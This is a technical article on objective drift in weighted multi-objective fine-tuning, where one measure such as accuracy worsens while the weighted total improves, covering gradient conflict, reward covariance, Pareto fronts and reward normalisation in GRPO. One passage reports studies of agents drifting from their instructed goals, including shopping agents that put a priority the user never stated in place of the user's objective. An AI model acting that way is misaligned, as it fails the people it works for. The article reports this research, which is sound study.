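# Objective drift in weighted multi-objective training: how weights and stopping times decide which objectives get worse

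## Weighted sums, early stopping and what counts as drift

Developers usually want a machine-learning model to do well on several measures at once, but the standard training algorithm improves a single number. They commonly give each measure a weight, add the weighted measures and train the model on the total. Objective drift occurs when one of these measures gets worse while the total improves. It is easy to miss because a chart of the total shows steady progress.

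Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small open language model, to give correct, clear and short answers to mathematics problems, with equal weight on the three aims. An answer counted as clear if it marked its final result and showed its steps, and as short if it used fewer tokens (word fragments) than the average answer up to then. Before training, the model solved 2% of the test problems and used 989 tokens per answer. After 315 training steps, it used 113 tokens per answer, and the share of clear answers had risen from 3% to 99%. Accuracy rose to about 50% early in training, then fell to 36% as the answers kept getting shorter.

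### The weighted sum and the training step

An objective is one quantity that training should improve. Its measure is either a loss, where lower is better, or a reward, where higher is better; a minus sign turns one into the other. With n losses, the weighted sum is

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₙLₙ(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the designer picks the weights w. Researchers call this reduction of many objectives to one number scalarization.

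Training lowers L in small steps. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient of every loss, written ∇Lᵢ, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters against the weighted sum of the gradients:

θ ← θ − η (w₁∇L₁ + w₂∇L₂ + … + wₙ∇Lₙ)

with η as the step size. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, separate parameters that serve one task from parameters that all tasks share. A task-specific parameter moves only for its own task, so the tasks compete over the shared ones. A language model assistant usually has no task-specific parameters at all. Each objective pulls on the same numbers, and a loss can rise in a step when the others outweigh its pull, a condition that an inequality between the gradients makes exact.

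The weights are more like a rate of exchange between the losses than a statement of what matters. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the sum stays the same if the second loss rises by four units for every unit that the first one falls, and the formula does not limit how far the second may rise. Marler and Arora (2010), in *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, studied what the weights mean as preferences and found fundamental deficiencies in the method as a way of stating preferences in advance.

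Outcomes can also be compared without weights. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says that one model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model that no other model dominates is Pareto optimal, and the results of all such models form the Pareto front. On the front, improving one objective makes at least one other worse. But this method often can't rank two models. As Sener and Koltun point out, if one model is better at the first task and another at the second, ranking them requires saying how much each task matters.

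### Stopping and checkpoints

The weights set the direction of training, and the length of the run determines how far it goes in that direction. Early stopping means ending a run before the weighted sum has converged. It began as a guard against overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training examples but gets worse on new ones. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* describes the basic method, which is to set aside part of the data as a validation set, measure the error on it every few passes through the training data, stop as soon as that error rises, and go back to the parameters from the previous measurement. Real validation curves are bumpy, so the first rise is a poor sign that the best point has passed. One of Prechelt's curves has 16 local minima before serious overfitting begins.

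Developers of language models tend to do this in reverse. According to Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *mSFT*, they train for longer than they expect to need, save copies of the model along the way (checkpoints), and afterwards keep the copy with the best benchmark scores. Either way, all the objectives share one stopping point. Koh and colleagues define a separate best stopping point for each task, when the model does best on that task's own validation set. They find that these points lie far apart, so any shared stopping point is too late for some tasks and too early for others.

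### Two kinds of fine-tuning

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, and weighted sums enter in two forms.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce example answers, token by token. The examples normally come from several datasets, such as mathematics, code and safety, which the developers mix at random. The mix sets a weight for each dataset's loss, although developers often don't choose these weights explicitly. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the algebra for pretraining, and the same algebra applies to SFT. If a share wₖ of the training examples comes from dataset k, the expected loss is the sum of the datasets' average losses, each multiplied by wₖ. A random mix of 9,000 mathematics examples and 1,000 safety examples puts weights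 of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two losses, even if nobody meant to give mathematics nine times the weight of safety. Some developers do set the shares on purpose. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how much the validation loss falls when data from each domain is added, and derives the proportions from those estimates.

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on its own answers instead of example answers. The model samples a group of answers to each prompt, a scoring rule or a second model gives each answer a reward on every objective, and the weighted sum of those rewards is the answer's score. The update depends on each answer's advantage, which measures how its score compares with the scores of the other answers in the group. In GRPO, a widely used method that *SVoT* (2026) describes, the advantage is the answer's score minus the group's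 average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

A made-up group of four answers, with equal weights on the three aims of the opening case, shows what this can do:

| Answer | Correct | Clear | Short | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1 |
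| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | +1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | −1 |

The average is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 1/6. The update makes B, which is wrong, more probable and A, which is correct, less probable. This happens even though every reward worked correctly, because the three rewards were combined into one number before the update, and each objective's contribution can't be recovered from it.

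### Three baselines for drift

To say that an objective got worse is to compare it with something. In the opening case, the accuracy at the end of training supports three different verdicts:

| Baseline | Accuracy at the baseline | Accuracy at the end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.020 | 0.359 | +0.339 |
| Own peak during the run | 0.500 | 0.359 | −0.141 |
| Training on accuracy alone | 0.535 | 0.359 | −0.176 |

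The run was a success compared with its start, but that is a low bar for an untuned model, which has not yet learned to mark its final answer in the form that the accuracy reward checks. When Lu and Jiang rewarded only clarity, accuracy still averaged 42% between steps 20 and 40, so much of the early gain probably came from learning the format. The start is a more useful baseline for a model that is already competent. The instruction-tuned version of the same model began at 48% and finished lower, at 38% to 46%, under nine of the ten weighting methods that Lu and Jiang tried.

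A developer can use the peak to judge whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better on this objective. Measuring from the peak somewhat overstates the loss, because the peak is the best of some sixty noisy measurements on about a hundred test problems. Accuracy also fell by 0.059 from its peak in the runs that rewarded only accuracy. So perhaps 0.08 of the 0.141 drop is due to the other two objectives, and the rest to noise and the ordinary instability of this kind of training.

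The comparison with training on accuracy alone measures how much accuracy is lost by training one model on all three aims. It requires an additional run for every objective, so many studies probably omit it. It can also reveal a shortfall in an objective that improved throughout training, because that objective may still end lower than it would have if trained alone. A shortfall in one objective can be acceptable if others improve enough. The model trained on accuracy alone wrote 505 tokens per answer, more than four times as many as the model trained on all three aims, so neither dominates the other. The less accurate model has the higher equal-weight score, at about 0.77 against 0.68, though the comparison is rough because each run judged brevity against its own average length. The optimiser followed the weights it was given, but equal weights make a point of clarity worth a point of accuracy,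 and few people who want help with mathematics would accept that trade.

"Drift" therefore means little until the baseline is stated.

### Related terms

The term "objective drift" has no settled meaning. In *PRAXIS* (2026) it means that the loss function changes from one training step to the next, whereas in the opening case the function stays the same and the values of its terms change. *CAVEAT* (2026) uses it for shopping agents that replace the user's objective with a priority the user never stated. When a request weighted two preferences equally, the agent usually bought the product that was best on the preference listed first (45 of 50 trials with one order and 41 of 50 with the other).

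Several older terms cover neighbouring ground:

- Negative transfer is the case where training on several tasks together gives a worse result on one of them than training on that task alone, which is how *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models* (2023) uses the term. It corresponds to the third baseline.
- Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability during later training on something else, as when a model learns dataset A, then dataset B, and can no longer do A. The old ability has no term in the current sum, so its weight is in effect zero.
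- Alignment tax is the loss of general abilities when developers train a model towards human preferences. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that it grew as the preference reward rose, and describes it as a kind of forgetting; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) insists that the two are fundamentally distinct.
- Cross-objective interference is Lu and Jiang's name for drift in the weighted training of language models, and it comes with a numerical test. An objective suffers interference if it falls from its peak by more than its usual step-to-step noise and by more than 15% of the range it covered in training, while at least one other objective improves after that peak.

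Lu and Jiang based the 15% threshold on their own runs. Accuracy lost at most 11% of its range when trained alone and 23% to 45% when trained with the other objectives, so they chose a value between the two. That is reasonable for their data, but another model or task might need a different threshold.

Agents can also drift from their goals after training, which is a separate matter from the choice of training weights or stopping time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) studies agents that depart from their instructed goal over a long task. The model's parameters stay fixed during the task, and only the text in its context changes. More recent models resist pressure to drift better. In a stock-trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), they mostly kept to their goal, but they often drifted when their context contained the record of a weaker agent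 that had already done so.

In the opening case, both the weights and the stopping time play a part, and the first question is how much each contributes. The three weights were equal, so their values alone do not explain why accuracy was the objective that got worse. Part of the reason may be that the objectives improve at different speeds. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), which used the same three objectives, found that conciseness improves quickly while accuracy needs continued learning. Stopping soon after step 30 would have kept accuracy near its peak, but the answers would have been longer. The second question is whether assistants in general show the same pattern, in supervised as well as reinforcement fine-tuning, or only a few small models do. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model of similar size, the same procedure improved all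 three objectives under most of the weighting methods.

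## How a falling total can hide a rising objective

Whether a loss rises in a training step depends on how the ratio of the weights compares with the lengths and directions of the gradients.

### One small step

Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two losses, and φ the angle between them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Recon*, start from a step on one loss alone. If the step is small, it changes the other loss by minus the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. A step on the weighted sum moves the parameters by −η(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂), so the same approximation gives

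ΔL₂ ≈ −η (w₁|g₁||g₂| cos φ + w₂|g₂|²)

The last term is the effect of L₂'s own gradient, which always lowers L₂. The term before it is the effect of the first loss's gradient. It lowers L₂ too if the angle is under 90 degrees, and raises it if the angle is wider. L₂ rises when the whole bracket is negative, that is, when

w₂/w₁ < −cos φ · |g₁|/|g₂|

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when cos φ is negative. By the inequality, a small step can raise L₂ only if the gradients conflict strongly enough. How negative cos φ must be depends on the weights and the gradient lengths.

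If the gradients are equally long and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the left side is 0.11. L₂ then rises once cos φ is below −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees, so almost any conflict between the gradients is enough to raise L₂. When the weights are equal but g₁ is four times as long as g₂, L₂ rises once cos φ is below −0.25, or about 104 degrees. Equal weights therefore do little to keep a loss with a short gradient from rising.

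The weighted sum can fall while one objective rises. With gradients of length 1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and cos φ = −0.5, a step lowers L₁ by 0.85η and raises L₂ by 0.35η. The weighted sum falls by 0.73η. If L₂ had stayed level, the sum would have fallen by 0.765η, a difference too small to see on a training chart. In general, the sum changes by −η|w₁g₁ + w₂g₂|², which is never positive, so a small enough step lowers it whatever happens to the individual objectives.

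With more than two objectives, several can together raise a loss that none of them would raise alone. An objective gets worse when the weighted dot products of its gradient with all the gradients, including its own, sum to less than zero. For example, three equally weighted losses might have gradients of equal length, two of which each have a cosine of −0.6 with the third. The third gradient's cosine with itself is 1, so adding the cosine for one of the others gives 0.4 and the third loss still falls, but adding both gives −0.2 and it rises.

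The formula ignores curvature, or how a gradient changes along the step. Yu and colleagues argue that this matters most when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the curvature is high. The slope at the start of the step then overestimates the gain for the dominant task and underestimates the damage to the other, so a step can pass the test above and still raise L₂.

The inequality also covers only the loss on the training data over one step, so it doesn't predict how good the finished model will be. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted the conflicting pairs of gradients in every epoch (one pass through the data) and found that the count correlated poorly with performance. *ForkMerge* (2023) likewise found no strong correlation between conflict and negative transfer, which could even be more severe when the gradients agreed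 closely. Its explanation is that a conflicting gradient may raise a task's training loss and yet reduce overfitting on that task. These findings are compatible with the inequality, but they make a count of conflicts weak evidence about drift on new data.

### Starting from a model that is already good

Fine-tuning often begins with a model that is near its best on the objective at risk. At a minimum of L₂ the gradient g₂ is zero, and the formula above predicts no change in either direction. The next term of the expansion then decides. For a movement Δ of the parameters,

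ΔL₂ ≈ g₂·Δ + ½ ΔᵀH₂Δ

where H₂, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply L₂ curves in each direction. With g₂ = 0 only the second term is left, and at a minimum it can't be negative. Any movement in a direction to which L₂ is sensitive makes L₂ worse, whether or not the new objective has anything against it.

One step raises L₂ only a little, because the rise is proportional to the square of the distance moved. Ten equal steps in the same direction raise it a hundred times as much. The weight on L₂ doesn't affect the first step, because it multiplies a gradient of zero. The gradient of L₂ starts to oppose the movement only after L₂ has risen.

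This account of forgetting goes back at least to *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), which showed that moving the parameters a given distance causes less forgetting when the first task's minimum is wide, meaning that the loss curves gently around it. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applied this account to language models tuned on one task after another. Models tuned on safety and then on a capability tended to forget more than models tuned in the opposite order, and the paper suggests that the curvature after the first task may be the reason.

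*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested the approximation on real fine-tuning, where the parameters move a long way, by comparing the predicted pretraining loss with the loss measured after fine-tuning. The formula usually predicted too high a loss. The gap was small at low fine-tuning learning rates and grew with the learning rate and with the amount of pretraining. The formula therefore works better as a rough upper limit on the damage than as an estimate of it.

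The assumption that g₂ is zero also needs checking. According to *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), curvature often dominates forgetting once the base model has reached a local optimum on the relevant abilities. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) measured the slope and curvature terms separately in small image networks. In one setting, where forgetting was slow, the slope term made up 57% of the damage because the network had not converged on the old task. With frozen pretrained features, the leftover gradient was small and curvature caused most of the damage. In a pretrained language model, curvature probably causes most of the damage to abilities the model has mastered, while the slope term probably causes much of the damage to those it has only half learned.

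### The same condition for rewards

In reinforcement fine-tuning, training changes how often the model gives each answer. Lu and Jiang derive a condition that needs no gradients, only the rewards of the sampled answers. They idealise one training step as a reweighting, which multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(ηs), where s is the answer's weighted score, and then rescales so that the probabilities again sum to 1. For small η, an answer's probability grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its score lies above or below the average. The mean reward on objective m therefore changes by

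ΔE[rₘ] ≈ η Cov(rₘ, s)

The law takes the covariance over the model's answers to each prompt, then averages it over prompts. An objective improves if the answers that do well on it also tend to have high total scores, and gets worse if they tend to have low total scores.

When s is a weighted sum of two rewards, the covariance for the second one splits into two parts:

Cov(r₂, s) = w₁ Cov(r₁, r₂) + w₂ Var(r₂)

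This has the same form as the bracket in the gradient formula, with the correlation between the rewards in place of cos φ and their standard deviations in place of the gradient lengths. If each reward has a variance of 0.04 and their correlation is −0.2, their covariance is −0.008. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is −0.0072 + 0.004 = −0.0032, so the second reward falls. At equal weights, it is −0.004 + 0.02 = +0.016, so the second reward rises. The sign changes when the second weight is one sixth.

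By this law, the update to the four made-up answers in the previous section leaves accuracy unchanged to first order, because the covariance of correctness with the score is exactly zero. The update favoured a wrong answer over a correct one, but it also favoured a correct answer over a wrong one. Clarity improves because its covariance with the score is 1/12. If answer C had been clear but wrong, the covariance for correctness would have been −1/48 and accuracy would have fallen.

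Lu and Jiang's own illustration has only two possible answers, one good and one bad as judged by objective m. If p is the probability of the bad answer, each step changes its log-odds by a constant amount:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + η(s_bad − s_good)

where p′ is the probability after the step. The covariance is p(1 − p)(r_good − r_bad)(s_good − s_bad). If the total score prefers the answer that objective m ranks lower, the covariance is negative at every p between 0 and 1, and objective m declines until the bad answer has taken over.

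Suppose the good answer is correct but long, the bad one is short but wrong, and the weights are 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity. The good answer then scores 0.4 and the bad one 0.6. If the model starts out giving the wrong answer 10% of the time and η is 1, it is right half the time after 11 steps and 10% of the time after 22. Over those 22 steps, the mean score rises from 0.42 to 0.58.

The sign of the covariance can change during a run because it depends on the answers the model currently gives. Suppose the example also includes a third answer, both long and wrong, that scores zero, and the model starts with 80% of these, 15% correct answers and 5% short wrong ones. Correct answers become more common as long as their score of 0.4 is above the average, which starts at 0.09. Accuracy rises from 15% to 39% in six steps. By then the average has passed 0.4, so accuracy falls to 28% at step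 10 and 5% at step 20. The rewards and weights stay the same throughout. Accuracy falls because the long wrong answers have disappeared, and the only other answers left are the short wrong ones, which score higher than the correct ones.

This resembles the rise and fall of accuracy in the opening case, but the resemblance may be misleading. In Lu and Jiang's runs, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the score was negative on almost none of the training prompts and the objectives' gradients rarely conflicted, so neither first-order test showed the decline. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the law covering only a single step, but that doesn't fully explain it, because a long decline is made up of single steps. Something in the real steps must differ from the idealised one. One possible explanation is that real training changes shared parameters, so an update on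 one prompt also alters the answers to others. Another is that the covariance was measured on training prompts and the decline on test prompts.

### Where the weighted sum comes to rest

Training on a weighted sum can settle only where the weighted gradients cancel:

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ = 0

The two weighted gradients can cancel even if neither gradient is zero. At such a point, the gradients usually point in exactly opposite directions, and either loss could still fall if it were trained alone. The gradients' lengths are inversely proportional to the weights, so the loss with the smaller weight has the longer gradient and is often still far from its own minimum.

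The simplest conflicting pair has a single parameter x:

L₁ = (x − 1)²/2 and L₂ = x²/2

The first loss, L₁, is lowest at x = 1, and the second, L₂, is lowest at x = 0. Suppose training starts at x = 0, where L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is at its minimum, and the weights w₁ and w₂ sum to 1. The derivative of the weighted sum is w₁(x − 1) + w₂x = x − w₁, so training ends at x = w₁.

| Weights | End point x | L₁ at the end | L₂ at the end | Weighted sum, start to end |
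|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 to 0.125 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.245 | 0.35 to 0.105 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.45 to 0.045 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.490 | 0.495 to 0.005 |

At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sum falls by 90% while L₂ rises from 0 to 0.405. At 0.99 and 0.01, the sum falls by 99% and L₂ ends even higher. Someone who looked only at the total would therefore prefer the second run, even though it makes L₂ worse.

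The one-step inequality holds throughout this path. For x between 0 and 1, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so cos φ is −1 and the inequality reduces to x < w₁. L₂ therefore rises at every step until x reaches w₁, where training stops.

The optimiser is working correctly here, because every x from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal. L₂ has drifted relative to its value at the start of the run. A run that starts at x = 1 with the same weights also ends at x = 0.9, but its L₂ improves from 0.5 to 0.405. Both runs fall short of the best value L₂ could reach if trained alone by the same amount.

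### When no weights reach the middle

In that example, each choice of weights gives a different point on the Pareto front, and a small change in the weights moves the result a little. This depends on the shape of the front. The attainable outcomes form a region in a plane, with L₁ on one axis and L₂ on the other. All outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Minimising the sum means sliding this line towards the origin until it touches the region at one last point. If the front curves towards the origin (a convex front), every point on it minimises the sum for some choice of weights. Only the ends do so if the front bulges away from the origin, and no choice of weights reaches the points between them.

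Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, gave the geometrical argument for a limit that was already well known in engineering design. They also explained why evenly spaced weights can bunch most of their results in one corner of a convex front. Each weighting picks out the place where the front has a certain slope, and those places may not be evenly spaced. A designer who gets similar models from five weightings therefore can't conclude that models with other trade-offs don't exist.

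As an example of the bulging case, suppose the best attainable outcomes form the quarter circle L₁² + L₂² = 1. With equal weights, the weighted sum is about 0.71 at the balanced outcome, where both losses are about 0.71, but only 0.5 at either end, where one loss is 0 and the other is 1. With weights of 0.51 on L₁ and 0.49 on L₂, the sum is lowest at the end where L₁ is 0 and L₂ is 1. Swapping the weights makes it lowest at the other end. Changing each weight by 0.02 therefore moves L₂ from its worst value to its best, and no choice of weights gives an outcome between the two ends.

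Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, describe how this looks to a developer. The weighted gradients cancel at a balanced outcome, but that outcome is a saddle point, so training moves away from it toward one end of the trade-off or the other. The starting parameters help determine which end. Changing the weight changes how many starting points lead to each end, but it does not let training settle at the outcomes between them. Developers seldom plot the two losses against each other, so they are likely to conclude that the weight is sensitive and needs more tuning.

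The shape of the front depends on the model as well as the losses. Degrave and Korshunova kept the problem, losses and optimiser the same and changed only the model, and got a convex front in one case and a bulging one in the other. They add that most real fronts mix the two shapes, and that nobody can draw the front of a practical neural network to check. So you usually can't know beforehand whether adjusting the weights will give gradual control over the trade-off.

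Training with rewards has a variant of the same problem, in which the front is straight. In the example with two answers, the model can mix a correct long answer and a wrong short one in any proportion, and the average rewards of the mixtures lie on a line between the two pure outcomes. Training that runs long enough makes the model always correct if the weight on accuracy is 0.51 and always wrong if it is 0.49. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes the change between these outcomes less abrupt.

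### What theory says about networks with several tasks

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out when weighted sums can reach the whole front in a simple kind of network trained to minimise squared error. The network has one shared linear layer of q units, which feeds a separate output for each of k tasks. If q is at least k, all the tasks can reach their best result at once, so the front is a single point, and minimising the weighted sum reaches it for any positive weights. The same is true of non-linear networks that are wide enough.

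If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for the shared units. Hu and colleagues prove that, for q = 1 and q = k − 1, the attainable region is a union of 2ᵏ⁻¹ curved surfaces. Balanced outcomes tend to lie in the valleys where these surfaces meet, and minimizing a weighted sum can't end there.

For q = 1, they also give a test for whether weights can reach the whole front. The tasks pass if flipping the signs of some of their best predictions can leave no two negatively correlated. Three tasks whose best predictions all correlate negatively with one another fail, because flipping one makes two of the correlations positive but leaves the third negative. If the predictions are random, the chance of passing shrinks exponentially with the number of tasks.

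Hu and colleagues applied the test to data from a robot arm, with three torques to predict and one shared unit, and the three tasks failed it. They then trained 100,000 models with random weights. The results gathered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where one or two tasks do well and the rest do badly, leaving much of the centre empty. Two methods that recalculate the weights from the gradients at each step did reach balanced outcomes in the centre.

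One way round the problem is to keep the weighted sum but pick one of two trained networks at random for each input. Hu and colleagues show that the system's expected losses then lie on the straight line between the two networks' losses, which fills in the bulge. On the quarter circle, choosing between the two ends with equal probability gives an average of 0.5 on both losses, better than the balanced model's 0.71. This may be undesirable if one of the losses measures safety, because the system would use the network with the worst safety loss on half of its inputs.

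These proofs cover linear networks in which all the tasks share the same inputs, so they do not transfer directly to language models. Practical results from larger networks are also more favourable to weighted sums. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that a plain sum of the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complex multi-task optimisers on popular supervised and reinforcement learning problems. This finding is compatible with the proofs, because a weighted sum can do as well as other methods on the usual benchmarks and still be unable to reach some balanced outcomes.

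The exception for wide networks probably applies to large language models trained on some mixes of objectives. Mathematics problems and safety prompts are different inputs, so a big enough model could in principle give the best answer to each. But extra capacity can't remove a conflict between objectives that score the same answer. If a correct solution needs 300 tokens, no model can give it in 100, and the weights determine how much accuracy to give up for brevity.

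## Why the weight written down is not the weight that acts

The nominal weight of an objective is the number that the designer writes in front of it. Its effective weight is the share of the actual update that it controls. The one-step inequality in the previous section already separates the two, because every weight in it multiplies the length of a gradient. A simple measure of the effective weight of objective i is therefore

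wᵢ|gᵢ| / (w₁|g₁| + … + wₙ|gₙ|)

If two objectives have equal nominal weights and gradients of lengths 4 and 1, their effective weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Effective weights show the relative size of each objective's contribution to the update, but they leave out the angles between the gradients, so they don't show whether the objectives conflict.

### The size of a loss and the length of its gradient

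Changing an objective's units changes its effective weight. If a designer switches an error from metres to millimetres, the squared error and its gradient both grow by a factor of a million.

The size of a loss is a poor guide to the length of its gradient. Adding 100 to a loss, for example, makes it larger without changing its gradient. *D2ML* (Nigam, Amara and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities in a network that predicts the activity of drug candidates in three kinds of laboratory test. With equal weights, the loss for the cheapest test averaged 82.2% of the total loss in the middle of training, but its gradient accounted for only 14.5% of the summed gradient lengths on the shared parameters. A developer who looked only at the losses would probably have reduced the weight of an objective whose gradient was already relatively small.

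One common remedy is to divide each loss by its own recent value. With squared errors this can overshoot. Suppose that two tasks have errors of 1 and 0.1, and that a small change in the parameters moves both errors at the same rate:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | 0.1 |
| Loss (half the squared error) | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Gradient length | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient length after dividing by the loss | 2 | 20 |

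The effective weight of the second task rises from 9% to 91%. The division has reversed the imbalance instead of removing it.

Bled and Pitié (2025), in *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems*, got mixed results from this remedy when they fine-tuned a network to repair damaged images. Tasks with small losses stopped contributing early and ended up worse than when trained alone. They then set the weights in inverse proportion to the losses from an earlier run. This cut the network's deficit at removing noise, compared with the network before fine-tuning, from 0.93 to 0.22 decibels, but turned a gain of 1.16 decibels at doubling an image's resolution into a loss of 0.70. Using 100 steps instead of 50 in the repair procedure restored a gain of 1.00, so the weights were not the only cause of the loss.

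In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found that some tasks produced much larger gradients than others during the reinforcement fine-tuning of language models, yet improved no more and sometimes much less. The larger gradients therefore didn't belong to the tasks with the most left to learn, where they would have done little harm. Differences in rewards or advantages did not explain the imbalance, so methods that adjust only those probably can't remove all of it.

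### Data share

The mix of datasets sets the weights in supervised fine-tuning, but the answer depends on what one counts. Many training programs average the loss over tokens, not over answers. Take two datasets of 1,000 answers each, with 900 tokens per answer in one and 100 in the other. They supply 900,000 and 100,000 tokens, so a mix that looks even acts as weights of 0.9 and 0.1. In general, a dataset with nₖ answers of average length ℓₖ gets the weight

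nₖℓₖ / (n₁ℓ₁ + … + nₘℓₘ)

where m is the number of datasets. The two effects multiply. If the 9,000 mathematics examples and 1,000 safety examples in the first section had these lengths, with the safety answers being the short ones, the weights would be 0.988 and 0.012. A ratio of nine to one in examples becomes 81 to one in tokens.

Averaging the loss within each answer, then over answers, restores the weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for the even mix. Each token of a short answer then counts nine times as much as each token of a long one. Token counts only roughly indicate how much an answer affects the gradient, since a long answer full of predictable tokens adds little to it.

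The same choice arises in reinforcement fine-tuning. The original form of GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group. Some later versions average over all the group's tokens at once, so a 900-token answer carries nine times the weight of a 100-token answer with the same advantage. When brevity is one of the objectives, the choice affects how strongly training pushes against long answers.

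### The spread of a reward

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AeSlides*, rearranged GRPO's formula for the advantage to show how much each reward contributes. With weights included, the advantage of an answer is

A = (w₁σ₁/σ) z₁ + … + (wₙσₙ/σ) zₙ

Here zₖ is the number of standard deviations by which the answer lies above the group's average on reward k, σₖ is the standard deviation of that reward within the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the weighted total. A reward's influence is therefore proportional to its weight times σₖ. A reward that takes the same value for every answer in the group has no influence, whatever its weight.

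Pan and colleagues simulated groups of eight answers with four rewards. They widened the spread of one reward while keeping the other three fixed, and found that it already dominated the advantage at about three times the spread of the others. A short calculation gives a similar result. If the rewards are uncorrelated and have spreads of 3, 1, 1 and 1, their total has a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.46. The advantage then has a correlation of 3/3.46 = 0.87 with the wide reward and 0.29 with each of the others. At ten times the spread, these correlations are 0.99 and 0.10.

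Two rewards on the same scale can also differ in spread. If a share p of the answers earn a yes-or-no reward, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half of them earn it and about 0.1 when 99% do. A safety reward that 99% of answers earn therefore has about a fifth of the influence of an equally weighted correctness reward that half of them earn.

Pan and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a language model with 30 billion parameters, to lay out presentation slides. They rewarded four things: the right page shape, little empty space, few colliding elements and a balanced layout. They tried two ways of evening out the rewards. Shaping maps each measurement onto a smooth scale from 0 to 1, and separate normalisation divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding. For every measure except page shape and total reward, lower is better:

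| Training | Right page shape | Empty space | Collisions | Imbalance | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.059 | 0.126 | 1.545 | 2.94 |
| Neither method | 77% | 0.068 | 0.144 | 0.963 | 3.21 |
| Separate normalisation only | 84% | 0.039 | 0.136 | 1.277 | 3.07 |
| Shaping only | 75% | 0.032 | 0.087 | 1.071 | 3.25 |
| Both | 85% | 0.033 | 0.072 | 1.111 | 3.35 |

The total in every row is the sum of the shaped rewards. With neither method, the total rose while empty space and collisions both drifted to worse levels than before training. Separate normalisation alone also left collisions worse than at the start. Shaping alone improved all four measures, so the experiment supports evening out the rewards in general more than it supports either method. Shaping also changes where rewards stop distinguishing between answers, so its benefit may not come only from evening out their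 spreads.

### Normalising the total or each reward

Even with equal spreads, dividing by the standard deviation of the total loses information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show this with two answers to one prompt and two rewards of 0 or 1 each. Their own method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. The table gives the advantages of the worse and the better answer, using the sample standard deviation:

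| Total rewards | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |

When one of two answers earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other answer the same credit whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it twice as much credit for earning both. GDPO then rescales the advantages over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

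Separate normalisation also evens out the influence of the rewards. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which uses the same idea, proves that the advantage has a correlation of 1/√K with each of K uncorrelated rewards. With four rewards, each correlation is 0.5, however much their spreads differ.

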